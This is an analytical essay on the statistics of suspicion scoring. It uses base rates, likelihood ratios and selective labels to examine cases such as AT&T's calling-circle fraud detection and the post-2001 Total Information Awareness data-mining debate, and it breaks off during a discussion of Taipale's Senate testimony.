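# Inferring Hostile Intent from Behavioural Similarity: How Reliable Proxy Features Are

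## How resemblance becomes a suspicion score

Armies, police forces, border agencies and companies often have to decide whether a stranger means harm, but they can rarely observe intent directly. Instead, they use records of phone calls, journeys, payments and group memberships. An analyst or a computer program looks for patterns shared by the records of people the organisation already regards as hostile, then searches for other people whose records show the same patterns. An observable trait that stands in for hidden intent is called a proxy feature; a typical example is changing phones often. Every use of this method raises the question of what a person's resemblance to known offenders shows about that person.

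To produce a suspicion score, an organisation starts with people it has already labelled as hostile or not. It gives each trait a weight based on how common the trait is in each group. It then adds up the weights of each person's traits in the population it wants to search, and flags everyone whose total passes a threshold. Machine-learning systems find the weights, and useful combinations of traits, automatically. An experienced officer may do something similar without writing down a number.

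### Identity, membership and intent

People who argue about suspicion scores often shift, without distinguishing them, between conclusions about identity (two records belong to the same person), membership (a person belongs to a certain group) and, most seriously, intent (a person means to do harm).

Forensic scientists face a similar problem in court and try to keep different levels of claim separate. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert work in England and Wales, distinguishes questions about the source of a trace, a person's actions and the offence. Intent belongs to the offence level, and experts should leave criminal liability to the court. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* gives as examples the source claim that glass on the defendant's clothes came from the smashed window, the activity claim that the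 defendant fired the gun, and the offence claim that the defendant committed murder.

Evidence that is strong at one level can be weak at the next. Gill (2019), a forensic geneticist, explains that an analyst cannot carry the strength of DNA evidence up to a higher level and has to do a separate calculation for each level. A man's blood on a coat may show beyond serious doubt that the blood is his, but it doesn't settle whether he was ever at the scene or what he did there.

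Linking two phone accounts to one customer is a source question in this sense, and hostile intent is an offence question. The forensic ladder has no separate rung for group membership, which may be one reason membership causes trouble. Membership can be evidence about a person's mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) reports the legal scholar Peter Tillers's argument that belonging to a gang can indicate what someone believes. But a group may include cooks, relatives and people who joined for protection, so inferring intent from membership requires separate evidence.

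The levels also differ in how easily anyone can check the answer. Ground truth is what a person really is or did, established independently of the system under test. For identity it is often easy to get, because a tester can take two records known to belong to one person and see whether the method links them. For membership it sometimes turns up later, in a confession or a captured document. For intent there may be nothing to check until the person acts, and there may never be anything if the organisation detains or kills the person first.

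### The arithmetic, on an invented population

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are hostile. The base rate, meaning the share of the population that is hostile, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that 60% of the hostile people and 10% of everyone else change phones often. An agency that flags every frequent phone-changer will flag 600 hostile people and 99,900 innocent ones.

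The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the rule flags, here 10%. The miss rate is the share of hostile people whom it fails to flag, here 40%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are hostile, here 600 out of 100,500, or about 0.6%. Anyone deciding what to do to a flagged person needs the precision, which can be very low even when the other two rates look respectable.

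The likelihood ratio connects them. It is how many times more common a trait is among hostile people than among innocent ones, so for phone-changing it is 60% divided by 10%, which is 6. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, takes a very simple form when one works in odds:

*odds of hostility after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of hostility before it*

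The odds that a person is hostile are 1 to 999 before the evidence and 6 to 999 after it, a probability of about 0.6%. A better trait might be sharing a chat group with a known member of the hostile organisation. If 50% of hostile people and 2% of innocent people do so, the likelihood ratio is 25, the odds become 25 to 999, and a flagged person has about a 2.4% probability of being hostile.

The likelihood ratio compares how common a feature is among hostile people with how common it is among everyone else, and labelled examples of hostile people supply only the first figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of prosecutors in a child abuse case who offer evidence that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is not evidence of abuse. Similarly, a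 study of captured fighters may find that nearly all of them changed phones often, but we can conclude very little from this until someone counts the innocent people who do too.

A second mistake is to treat the false-positive rate as the probability that a flagged person is innocent. In the invented region, a man who changes phones often is 0.6% likely to be hostile, not 90%, even though only one innocent person in ten changes phones that often. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and neglecting the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to state explicitly that strong support for a proposition does not make it more likely than its alternative, since that depends on all the other evidence.

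*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that for a yes-or-no flag to reach a given precision, its likelihood ratio must be at least the desired odds that a flagged person is hostile, multiplied by the initial odds against hostility. For half of flagged people to be hostile, the ratio must be at least 9 when the base rate is 10%, 19 when it is 5%, 99 when it is 1%, and 999 at the invented region's 0.1%. The bound follows from Bayes' rule alone, so it applies whether the flag comes from a neural network, a points system or a detective's hunch.

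A weak trait is still evidence. Learning that somebody frequently changes phones multiplies the odds that they are hostile by six, and dismissing it because most people who do so are innocent is also a mistake (the defence attorney's fallacy). The resulting probability depends heavily on the starting one. Suppose investigators have other good reasons to look at 100 people, 10 of whom are hostile, and the traits are as common among the hostile and the innocent in this group as they are elsewhere. A person in the group who shares a chat group with a known member then has about a 74% probability of being hostile, compared with 2.4% for someone with the same trait in the open population. This is the strongest argument for scoring by resemblance, and it is a good one provided investigators did not narrow the pool using the same traits under another name.

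The starting point also explains how a poor system can pass its tests. If the agency tests the phone rule on 500 hostile and 500 innocent people, the rule flags 300 of the hostile people and 50 of the innocent ones, a precision of 86%. In the region, the same rule has a precision of 0.6%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the phone rule classifies 90% of the region's inhabitants correctly, while a rule that flags nobody classifies 99.9% correctly. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) shows that, in general, if error rates stay fixed as the event gets rarer, precision approaches zero even while accuracy still looks good.

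Researchers also often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. AUC does not change when hostile people become rarer, but precision, the share of flagged people who are hostile, falls. Pollanen calculates that a score with an AUC of 0.70 might have a precision of around 70% where half the population are targets and around 10% where 3% are.

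### Counting the same evidence twice

An obvious remedy is to require more than one trait. If the two traits are unrelated among the hostile people and also among the innocent, 30% of the hostile people in the invented region both change phones often and share a group with a known member, compared with only 0.2% of the innocent. The likelihood ratios then multiply (6 × 25 = 150), and the probability that a person with both traits is hostile rises to about 13%. A score that adds up weights does the same calculation, because the weights are logarithms and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. But 70% of the hostile people lack at least one of the traits and are missed.

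The calculation can go wrong by treating the two features as unrelated. Suppose the chat group with a known member is an aid group for displaced people. They lose phones, borrow them, and buy new SIM cards whenever they cross a border, so 60% of the innocent members change phones often, the same share as among the hostile members. Once the agency knows that somebody is in the group, frequent phone changes provide no further evidence, and the probability that the person is hostile falls back to 2.4%.

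| Rule in the invented region | Hostile people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes phones often | 600 | 99,900 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Shares a group with a known member | 500 | 19,980 | 25 | 2.4% |
| Both, traits unrelated | 300 | 1,998 | 150 | 13% |
| Both, 60% of innocent group members change phones | 300 | 11,988 | 25 | 2.4% |

An agency that measured each trait perfectly, but only separately, would still believe the third row if the fourth were true. Its estimate would be wrong by a factor of more than five. To find out which row is correct, it would have to count innocent people who have both traits.

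The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same error with two security cameras pointing at one spot. If one camera films a man who only looks like the defendant, the other probably will too, so a prosecutor who presents the recordings as independent sightings is counting one sighting twice.

Traits that come from people's social lives are especially likely to overlap like this. Contacts are informative partly because of homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. But social ties are confounded, because something people already share, such as a home district or a war they fled, may cause both the tie and the behaviour. In the aid group, displacement caused both.

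Long observation has a similar weakness, because repeated records of the same habit are not independent evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) uses a heuristic from survey statistics to estimate that, if a person's habits persist for about 30 days at a time, a year of daily location records is worth about six independent observations. The exact number hardly matters. If a man visits his mother near a suspect address every Sunday, all the recorded visits together amount to one fact about him.

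Requiring many matches doesn't solve the problem either. Pollanen imagines a system that monitors 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person matches by chance half a percent of the time, and flags anyone with 15 matches. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10^35, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an average innocent person matches five. In a city of a million innocent people it flags about 226, even if all the indicators are independent. If there are only a handful of real targets, most of the flags are wrong.

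DNA matching rarely produces a false match, even in a large database. A laboratory compares one complete profile with another, and the chance that a stranger matches is around one in 10^12, so a search of a million profiles would produce a false match about once in a million searches. Matching against a profile of suspicious behaviour is less exact, because nobody knows in advance which coincidences a hostile person must show, and the system has to accept many different combinations. The success of a matching method at identifying people is therefore not evidence that matching can detect hostile intent.

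### Where the labelled examples come from

So far the invented agency has known the true percentages. A real agency estimates them from labelled examples, who are people somebody caught, watched or denounced. Suppose the agency has identified 100 of the region's 1,000 hostile people, most of them because an officer noticed that they changed phones often. If 95 of those 100 change phones often, compared with 60% of all hostile people, the agency will calculate a likelihood ratio of 9.5 when the true ratio is 6. It will also estimate its miss rate at 5% when it is 40%, because its examples include too few of the hostile people who don't change phones often.

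The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a test on the available records measures error only among those it accepted, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

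Collecting more of the same data does not help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate on the labelled people can differ from the true one however large the sample, because the labelled people are a different population. Statistical reweighting can make up for a kind of person who is rare among the labelled examples, but not for a kind who never appears there. This may be why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, found that the standard methods often fail even when the analyst can see every relevant fact about the labelled people.

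Using the score can make matters worse because it determines whom the agency looks at next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example. The decision-maker sees outcomes only for people the current model selects, the model selects only people with a certain trait, and everyone it selects turns out to be a positive. Each retraining then raises the weight on the trait to the highest value allowed, and the data can never lower it because they no longer include outcomes for people without the trait.

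The labels may also be wrong. Arrests partly reflect where the police were looking, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that they are a flawed measure of reoffending because they are biased. When an automatic detection rule picks the examples, the errors are systematic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) observes that the same rule generates both the false and the true examples, so the false ones have their own pattern. A program trained on them can learn that pattern as if it marked true examples.

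*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) argues that a biased starting set does not always produce a biased score. In its model, a prejudiced human decides who enters the training data, but the resulting score need not inherit the prejudice and can reverse it for some prediction tasks. This holds only if the outcome is measured correctly for the people selected. The score can still inherit the prejudice if the program learns to predict the human's decision, or if everyone the human passed over is counted as a negative. Suspicion scoring is prone to both errors, because "known hostile" often means that an analyst once decided so, and people no analyst ever examined are labelled innocent by default. Positive-unlabelled learning is a more careful method, which trains on some known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown. It uses the base rate explicitly, so someone has to find out what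 that rate is.

### When the score moves somewhere else

A likelihood ratio describes a trait in a particular population at a particular time. Suppose the agency applied the phone rule in a region neighbouring the invented one, where SIM cards are cheap, the network is bad, and 30% of innocent people change phones often. The ratio would fall from 6 to 2 and precision from 0.6% to 0.2%, even with the same number of hostile people behaving as before. The ratio would also fall in the original region, to 1, if hostile people learned of the rule and started keeping their phones as long as everyone else does. The agency would still flag 100,000 people, but they would be no more likely to be hostile than anyone else.

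Surveillance can do the same damage without anyone's behaviour changing. Pollanen compares two imaginary groups in which 3% of people are targets, scored by the same rule on the same ten recorded risk markers. An innocent person has a 15% chance of having any given marker on file in the group that the authorities watch lightly, and a 35% chance in the group they watch closely, because they record more about that group. The rule catches 62% of the targets in both groups, but a flag is right 64% of the time in the lightly watched group and 11% of the time in the closely watched one. The model is stylised, and it assumes that closer watching adds no markers to the targets' files. If it adds some, the difference in how often flags are right narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold.

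When a score performs badly in a new place, the usual fix is to recalibrate it by rescaling the numbers to match the frequencies observed there. This is useful because it stops the agency from mistaking an 11% probability for 64%. But rescaling keeps people in the same order, so each rescaled cut-off flags the same people as before, with the same likelihood ratio, and separating them better requires better evidence.

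Even if its threshold never changes, a system will flag a larger share of innocent people as it collects more indicators. In an example from Pollanen's 2025 paper, a border agency starts with 100 indicators, each with a 1% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone who matches at least five. At first that catches about 0.4% of innocent travellers. If the number of indicators grows by half every year, then after four years the average innocent traveller matches five by chance, and the system flags more than half of them. A threshold of ten would delay this by less than two years.

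## Telephone fraud: recognising a returning customer by calling pattern

Around 2001, the American telephone company AT&T offered some of the best conditions for scoring people by resemblance. It was losing money to people who opened accounts with no intention of paying, ran up bills until it disconnected them, and came back under another name. Since many of them used stolen identities, the name and address on a new account were little help in recognising them. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history of AT&T's work on the problem, reports that rearranging the letters of a name was sometimes enough to get past the sales staff. But someone with a new phone number usually keeps calling the same friends and relatives.

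In *Communities of Interest* (2001), the AT&T researchers Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky defined a number's community of interest as the small network of numbers it exchanges the most calls with, giving more weight to recent calls. They used these networks to ask whether a new account belonged to a customer the company had already cut off, and whether an account in contact with fraudulent accounts was likely to be fraudulent itself. The evidence for the first use, which infers identity, differs in strength from the evidence for the second, which infers conduct.

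### How AT&T stored a calling circle

AT&T's network had hundreds of millions of numbers and gained hundreds of millions of new links a day, so the researchers had to decide how much of the past to keep. A record of one day's calls would change too much from day to day, and a record of every call ever made would hardly change at all. Keeping the last 30 days would mean storing 30 separate daily networks, and a call from four weeks ago would count as much as one from yesterday. They chose a running average, which a program can update once a day from two things, the stored weights and the day's calls:

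*new weight = 0.85 × old weight + 0.15 × today's calls*

"Calls" here can mean either the number of calls or their total length. After the update, the program keeps the nine heaviest incoming links and the nine heaviest outgoing ones, and adds everything else to a single entry called "other". Becker and colleagues give a worked example, from which these rows come:

| Number | Old weight | Today's calls | New weight |
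|---|---|---|---|
| 756-2656 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 652-4132 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 653-4231 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 543-6547 | not on the list | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| 526-4532 | 0.2 | 0 | dropped into "other" |

Before that day, the customer had never called 543-6547 often enough for it to make the list, but that day it had more traffic than any other number. It still enters the list well below the regular contacts, and its weight will fade if the calls stop. After thirty days, a call contributes about 0.1% as much to the average as it did at first.

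Cortes and colleagues chose a list of nine contacts because most residential long-distance accounts had nine or fewer. They also thought a longer list could do harm, since a few percent of all calls are misdialled.

In *Building an Effective Representation for Dynamic Networks*, a later study of 1,092 numbers over a year, Hill, Agarwal and colleagues (2005) found that one number in twenty called more than 175 others. Yet when older calls were discounted by a daily decay factor of 0.90, the top 15 outgoing contacts retained at least 95% of the calling weight for 95% of the numbers. Most people concentrate their calls on a few others, so a short list of those contacts can be used to recognise them.

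### Matching a new account to a disconnected one

The matching program compares the calling circles of new accounts with those in a library of about 1,000 recently confirmed fraudulent accounts. AT&T saw tens of thousands of new accounts every day, so the program has to compute tens of millions of distances between circles. Cortes and colleagues used only direct contacts for the new accounts' circles but also included contacts of contacts for the known fraudsters.

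The distance depends on how many numbers the two circles share and which ones. Sharing an airline's booking line is almost no evidence, because so many innocent customers call it. The most informative shared contact is one that hardly anyone except the two accounts calls. In the terms of the previous section, a rare shared contact has a high likelihood ratio, and the researchers designed the distance to give such contacts more weight.

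Hill and colleagues report that, in production at AT&T, the system sent fraud experts 50 to 100 cases a day, each pairing a known fraudulent account with a new account that might belong to the same person. In one week of November 2004 it produced 412 cases, and after investigation the experts judged 217 of the new accounts to be fraudulent, a precision of 53%.

This is a strong result for a search of that size. Hill and colleagues do not report what share of new accounts belonged to returning fraudsters. Flags with a precision of 53% would need a likelihood ratio of about 110 if that share was one in a hundred, and about 1,100 if it was one in a thousand. The best single trait in the invented region had a likelihood ratio of 25.

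The rest of their evaluation measured how well the system ranked those 412 cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between old and new accounts was 0.37 for the fraudulent cases and 0.12 for the others. The production system halved the weight of old calls in under a week and kept nine contacts in each direction. Hill and colleagues tried a memory nearly four times as long and kept roughly 20 incoming and 40 outgoing contacts, which raised the AUC from 0.785 to 0.831. They expected this to catch a few extra cases a week.

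The experts examined only accounts that the system had already flagged, so this test did not measure how many returning fraudsters the system missed, and the AUC describes a preselected group rather than all new customers. The labels were also not fully independent of the score. Hill and colleagues write that the number of shared contacts was among the most important facts for the investigators, so an expert might have confirmed a match partly because of the same overlap that produced it. But the experts also telephoned the customer and ran background checks, according to Becker and colleagues.

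More recent work supports the idea that calling behaviour is personal and stable. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the phone records of 43,606 people. The network used patterns such as the timing, direction and length of calls and texts, but not the numbers called. Given one week of a person's records, including the interactions of their contacts, it identified that person in the earlier data 52% of the time. Using only the person's interactions with their direct contacts, it was right 15% of the time. When contacts' interactions were included, it was still right 24% of the time after 20 weeks.

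But in that experiment the person was always somewhere in the data. A phone company's problem is harder in one respect, because most new customers match no one in the fraud library and the system has to recognise that. Picking the nearest candidate for every new account would produce a false match for nearly all of them. The size of the system also matters. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for predicting how the share of people correctly identified changes as a system grows.

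### Scoring an account by its contacts

Cortes and colleagues also used calling circles to score an account by the labels of the accounts around it, which they called guilt by association. A week after a new account became active, a program built its calling circle and marked the numbers that security staff had already labelled fraudulent. It then ranked the new accounts by how much fraud surrounded them. In one example, the company had recently shut down five of the numbers around a new suspect.

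The researchers sent 105 cases to network security and plotted the share that turned out to be fraudulent against the number of fraudulent accounts in each account's circle. The share rose with that number, with some noise. Half of the ten points are based on four cases or fewer, and the vertical scale starts at 40%, which suggests that fraud was already common among the accounts sent. The plot is good evidence that more fraudulent contacts meant more risk among suspicious accounts, but it does not measure the risk for an ordinary new customer who knows one fraudster.

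They also compared how many steps separated fraudulent and legitimate accounts from the nearest fraudulent one. *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reproduced the chart. One commenter read it as showing that about 60% of fraudulent accounts were within two steps of another fraudulent account, while more than 60% of legitimate ones were at least four steps away. Another assumed that 15% of innocent people were within two steps, and considered a population of one million in which one person in a thousand was a bad actor. Flagging everyone within two steps would then flag 600 bad actors and 149,850 innocent people, a precision of 0.4%.

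The post reports that the FBI had asked phone companies for community-of-interest analysis, according to government documents studied by *The New York Times*. Verizon said it had no such technology. AT&T did, but its success against fraud came from ranking new accounts and passing the top of the list to investigators. A two-step rule applied to the whole country does neither.

Even within fraud detection, contact with a fraudulent account can mean different things. Becker and colleagues describe owners of adult chat lines who posed as florists or sweet shops, took out toll-free numbers, sometimes with stolen credit cards, and left the bills unpaid. When AT&T shut one line down, the owner started another under a new false name. The company found the new line by watching which numbers the old line's callers dialled next. Those callers had good reason to contact a fraudulent account and were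 not necessarily doing anything wrong. Their calls helped identify the chat line, but a program that spread suspicion equally in both directions between callers and the line would have scored the callers as fraud risks too.

Identifying groups of people who move together raises a similar problem. In *Finding Tribes*, Friedland and Jensen used the employment histories of about 2.5 million people in the American securities industry to look for stockbrokers who had changed jobs together. The regulator suspected that colluding brokers moved as a group. Counting shared jobs alone would be misleading, because firms merge and whole offices move at once. At 73% of branches with fewer than ten employees, at least 90% of the staff later worked at the same other branch.

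Friedland and Jensen estimated how common each job move was and looked for pairs whose shared career path was unlikely to be a coincidence. The groups they found had a higher risk of fraud. Friedland and Jensen also expected some groups to be harmless friends who had recruited one another, which an unusual shared career cannot rule out.

### Why AT&T could trust the matches

Telephone fraud was common enough to be worth looking for. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, cites a 1997 trade estimate that American telecommunications companies lost between 4% and 6% of revenue to it. The estimate doesn't give the share of accounts that were fraudulent, and Cahill and colleagues warn that when fraud is a small part of traffic, a system may be much more likely to annoy a legitimate customer than to detect a fraudster. But AT&T had thousands of confirmed cases to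 learn from, and new ones arrived every day.

The phone company quickly found out whether its suspicions were right. Becker and colleagues describe giving the fraud team a ranked list of suspected returning debtors and receiving the results of the investigations at the end of the same day. Those results became labelled examples for improving the model. The company also learned about some missed fraud without investigating, because millions of customers read their bills and complained about calls they had not made. These complaints gave it a rough idea of its miss rate, at least for fraud that showed up on an innocent customer's bill. Someone who opened an account and never paid would eventually appear in the records as a bad debt.

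The errors also did little harm as long as a person made the decision. A wrongly suspected customer might get a phone call from an investigator. Becker and colleagues treated alerts as clues, and argued that the false alarm rate would have to be zero if software alone could disconnect a business. Hill and colleagues hoped that scores would eventually become reliable enough to remove the expert from the process. If AT&T had removed its experts in November 2004 and disconnected everyone on the list, it would have cut off, in one week, 195 accounts that those experts thought should stay open.

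Finally, the calling pattern was hard to fake. Becker and colleagues describe fraudsters who worked out the company's alarm thresholds and kept their calls short until they felt safe. To escape the matching program, though, a returning customer would have to stop calling friends and family, or at least call them from another phone. The method was designed to recognise customers who had changed phones, and AT&T did not need to treat a change of phone as suspicious, as some later military systems did. However, Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they had tuned their system on ordinary users and that fraudsters could learn how it worked and adapt.

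### Relatives, roommates and the question of intent

The people most likely to share a fraudster's calling circle are those who live with him. Suppose AT&T disconnects a man for non-payment and his wife then opens an account in her own name. Both of them call his mother, her sister and the children's school. The distance measure gives most weight to contacts that few other people call, which helps it rule out strangers but makes it bad at telling spouses apart, because they share many of those contacts. An investigator could often resolve such a case with one phone call. Hill and colleagues do not say how many of the 195 non-fraudulent cases were relatives or roommates.

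Some of the 195 may even have been correct matches. The experts were deciding whether to shut down the new account, and a former debtor who returned and meant to pay could reasonably keep it. Becker and colleagues note that there is a fine line between being unwilling to pay and being unable to. A perfect match of calling circles can establish that two accounts belong to the same person, but not what that person intends. AT&T could act without knowing this because it already had an unpaid bill, and a company may refuse service to someone who owes it money without proving that they plan to leave another bill unpaid.

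*CallMine* (2023), a study of phone-call records, describes a group of callers who behaved very much like confirmed fraudsters and clearly unlike normal users, though none of them had a fraud label. They may be uncaught fraudsters, and the resemblance is a good reason to investigate them, but investigators would need other evidence to confirm fraud.

### Linked accounts on platforms and AI services

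Online platforms have a larger version of AT&T's problem, because one person can open thousands of accounts. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), the summary of an engineering talk, describes how LinkedIn first grouped accounts that shared characteristics and then classified each group as benign or malicious. Separating these steps is sensible because colleagues in one office may also share many characteristics.

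New accounts are hard to judge by their contacts. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, a study of fake accounts on Facebook, explain that a new fake account has too few connections for its network to look much different from a new real user's. AT&T waited a week for a calling circle to form before scoring a new account by its contacts, but a fake account can do damage while a platform waits.

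Companies that sell access to AI models also have to deal with people who return after a ban or run many accounts at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports in 2025 on accounts they had banned for misuse, including groups of accounts acting together. Such confirmed cases show that linking accounts can expose abuse, but an error rate can't be calculated from them alone. For that, a company would have to publish how many linked accounts its staff reviewed and how many turned out to be unrelated or harmless, the equivalent of AT&T's 412 and 195. It would also need a way to discover wrongful bans, such as appeals reviewed by someone independent of the original decision, because an AI company may have no unpaid bill to later confirm that a ban was right.

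## Searching records for terrorists: the dispute after 2001 and the European passenger data

AT&T could recognise returning debtors because it had thousands of confirmed cases to compare them with. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government attempted the much harder task of finding terrorists in everyday records before they acted. In 2002 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Total Information Awareness (TIA). John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, reasoned that terrorists must make transactions to carry out an attack, and that software might be able to pick these out from everyone else's.

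The Total Information Awareness (TIA) program took the September 11 hijackers as its model. According to the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, an appendix to a 2008 report, the hijackers' flight training, late cash purchases of one-way tickets, foreign bank deposits and phone records could be seen in retrospect as a warning, even if no single action was unlawful. TIA's designers wanted to find such patterns and then the people who fitted them, whom the authorities would investigate in the ordinary way.

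Congress cut off funding for DARPA's program in 2003 after a public outcry over privacy. Much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, while the work on protecting privacy stopped. DARPA had proposed a way to evaluate the tools, but no results ever became public, so supporters and critics had to argue from arithmetic and simulation.

### The flood of false alarms

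In January 2003 the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told Congress that screening the whole country every month could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year, even if the system classified 99.9% of records correctly, which the committee thought unachievable. *Scientific American* made a similar estimate. If there were 1,000 terrorists in the United States and the system had a 99% success rate, it would miss ten of them and wrongly flag 2.8 million innocent people, about 2,800 for every terrorist flagged.

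Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, quote both estimates and find a mistake in the first. The ACM committee added up the monthly errors as if each month's screening would flag different innocent people. A system that misjudges somebody one month will probably misjudge them again the next, so the yearly total may be up to ten times too high. Even a tenth of that total would mean about 300,000 innocent people flagged each year.

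The best-known version of the objection came from Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), they distinguish two kinds of search. A subject-based search starts with a known person and follows their links, while a pattern-based search starts with a statistical profile and looks for people who match it. Jonas and Harper objected only to pattern-based searches.

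Jonas and Harper first argue that a program has too few labelled examples of terrorism to learn from. Companies that look for credit-card fraud have many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last in planning and execution, so there is no stable pattern to learn. They also object to searching for unusual behaviour instead, because everyone is unusual in some respect and terrorists could defeat the search by behaving normally.

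The second argument is that searching for rare targets produces many false positives. Jonas and Harper note that even in direct marketing, where companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on prediction, more than 90% of the people selected don't respond. A wasted letter costs about a dollar, while a wasted terrorism investigation takes up officers' time and intrudes on an innocent person.

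They also had a real example from shortly after the attacks, when Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were among the dead hijackers. A random list of that length would almost certainly have contained none of the 19, so his list was far better than chance, but its precision was only 0.4%.

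Whether a 0.4% hit rate is useless depends on how investigators follow up. They could run a quick background check on 1,200 people, and few would have complained about the workload if that had exposed five hijackers in August 2001. The more serious problem is that Asher made his list when the attackers and their methods were already known, so it doesn't show what the same software would have found beforehand.

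Hindsight also makes the method that Jonas and Harper prefer look better than it is. US agencies already knew of two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Various members of the group shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer account. Jonas and Harper argue that investigators who followed these links could have disrupted the plot. They are probably right, but they don't count the innocent neighbours, landlords and acquaintances whom the same links would have reached.

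### Jensen's simulation

Jensen and colleagues thought the critics had shown the flaws of a system that nobody competent would build. The standard calculation describes a system that treats people as unrelated records and classifies each one once, as "terrorist" or "not terrorist". A better system could rank people, use the links between them, and revise its first estimates. DARPA helped fund the research, but the researchers said their paper neither defended nor criticised any particular system.

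They simulated 1,000 clusters of five people, representing families, social groups or terrorist cells. (Cells of about five carried out the September attacks.) Each cluster had a 2% chance of being hostile, and everyone in it had the same label, so about 100 of the 5,000 people were hostile. Every person started four links to others, and each link had a 50% chance of staying inside the cluster.

The researchers did not build a classifier. They drew each person's first score at random from one of two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. The average was 0 for innocent people and 1.5 for hostile ones, so the first scores were informative but overlapped a good deal. The second round used a simple rule:

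*second score = average of a person's own first score and the first scores of everyone linked to that person*

This works because members of a cluster are often linked to each other. If a hostile person happened to get a low first score, their hostile contacts usually scored higher, so averaging cancels some of the error. It does the same for innocent people whose first scores were too high, because their innocent contacts usually scored lower.

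For any given share of hostile people caught, the second round flagged fewer innocent people than the first. Jensen and colleagues then varied the settings, running 100 trials for each combination. The second round did better when the first classifier was better and when more links stayed inside clusters. When people had few links, its performance fell sharply as more of those links went outside their cluster.

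They report these results as curves and as AUC, which ignores how rare the targets are. By a rough calculation from their settings, the first round has to flag nearly 7% of the innocent people to catch half of the hostile ones, while the second has to flag only about 2%. Among the 5,000 simulated people, the second round therefore raises precision from 13% to about a third.

But Jensen and colleagues say that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than one in 10,000 Americans, and the simulated population had 200 times that proportion. At one in 10,000, with everything else the same, the second round raises precision from under 0.1% to about 0.3%. A flagged person is then three or four times as likely to be a potential terrorist, but more than 99% of the flagged people would still be innocent.

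They also tested a way to collect less data. The system first gathers basic information on everybody and picks the 2% with the highest scores. It then collects the links of those people and of the people they are connected to, and recalculates the scores for both groups. Everybody else keeps their first score. Accuracy was lower than with full access but still moderately high, and the system needed complete records on only about 10% of the population.

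This was an important reply because most critics of TIA had assumed one giant database. But the saving is smaller than it sounds. In a country of 300 million, the same percentages would put 6 million people in the first group and require full records on 30 million, most of them included because they knew somebody with a high score.

Jensen and colleagues set out conditions for the method to work. Links must connect people of the same kind often enough, or the second round adds little. Hostile people must also have links to other hostile people, so the method gives almost no advantage against someone acting alone. And the links must be hard to fake or avoid, because terrorists could stop phoning each other, add misleading contacts or use false identities.

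The method assumes that the first round's mistakes are unrelated to the links, and this is the condition most likely to fail in practice. If the first classifier gives points for trips to a certain country and for sending money there, the members of an immigrant family would get high scores together, and averaging would reinforce the mistake. Jensen and colleagues say that this assumption is almost certainly false in many cases, and that a practical system would need first-round traits known to be independent of the links. Ignoring this dependence is the same error as counting two overlapping traits as separate evidence.

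### Taipale's defence and Harper's answer

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, argued for staged searches in testimony to the US Senate. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, accepts that a single test for a rare target produces mostly false alarms. If there are 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a test that is 99.9% accurate flags 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged are terrorists.

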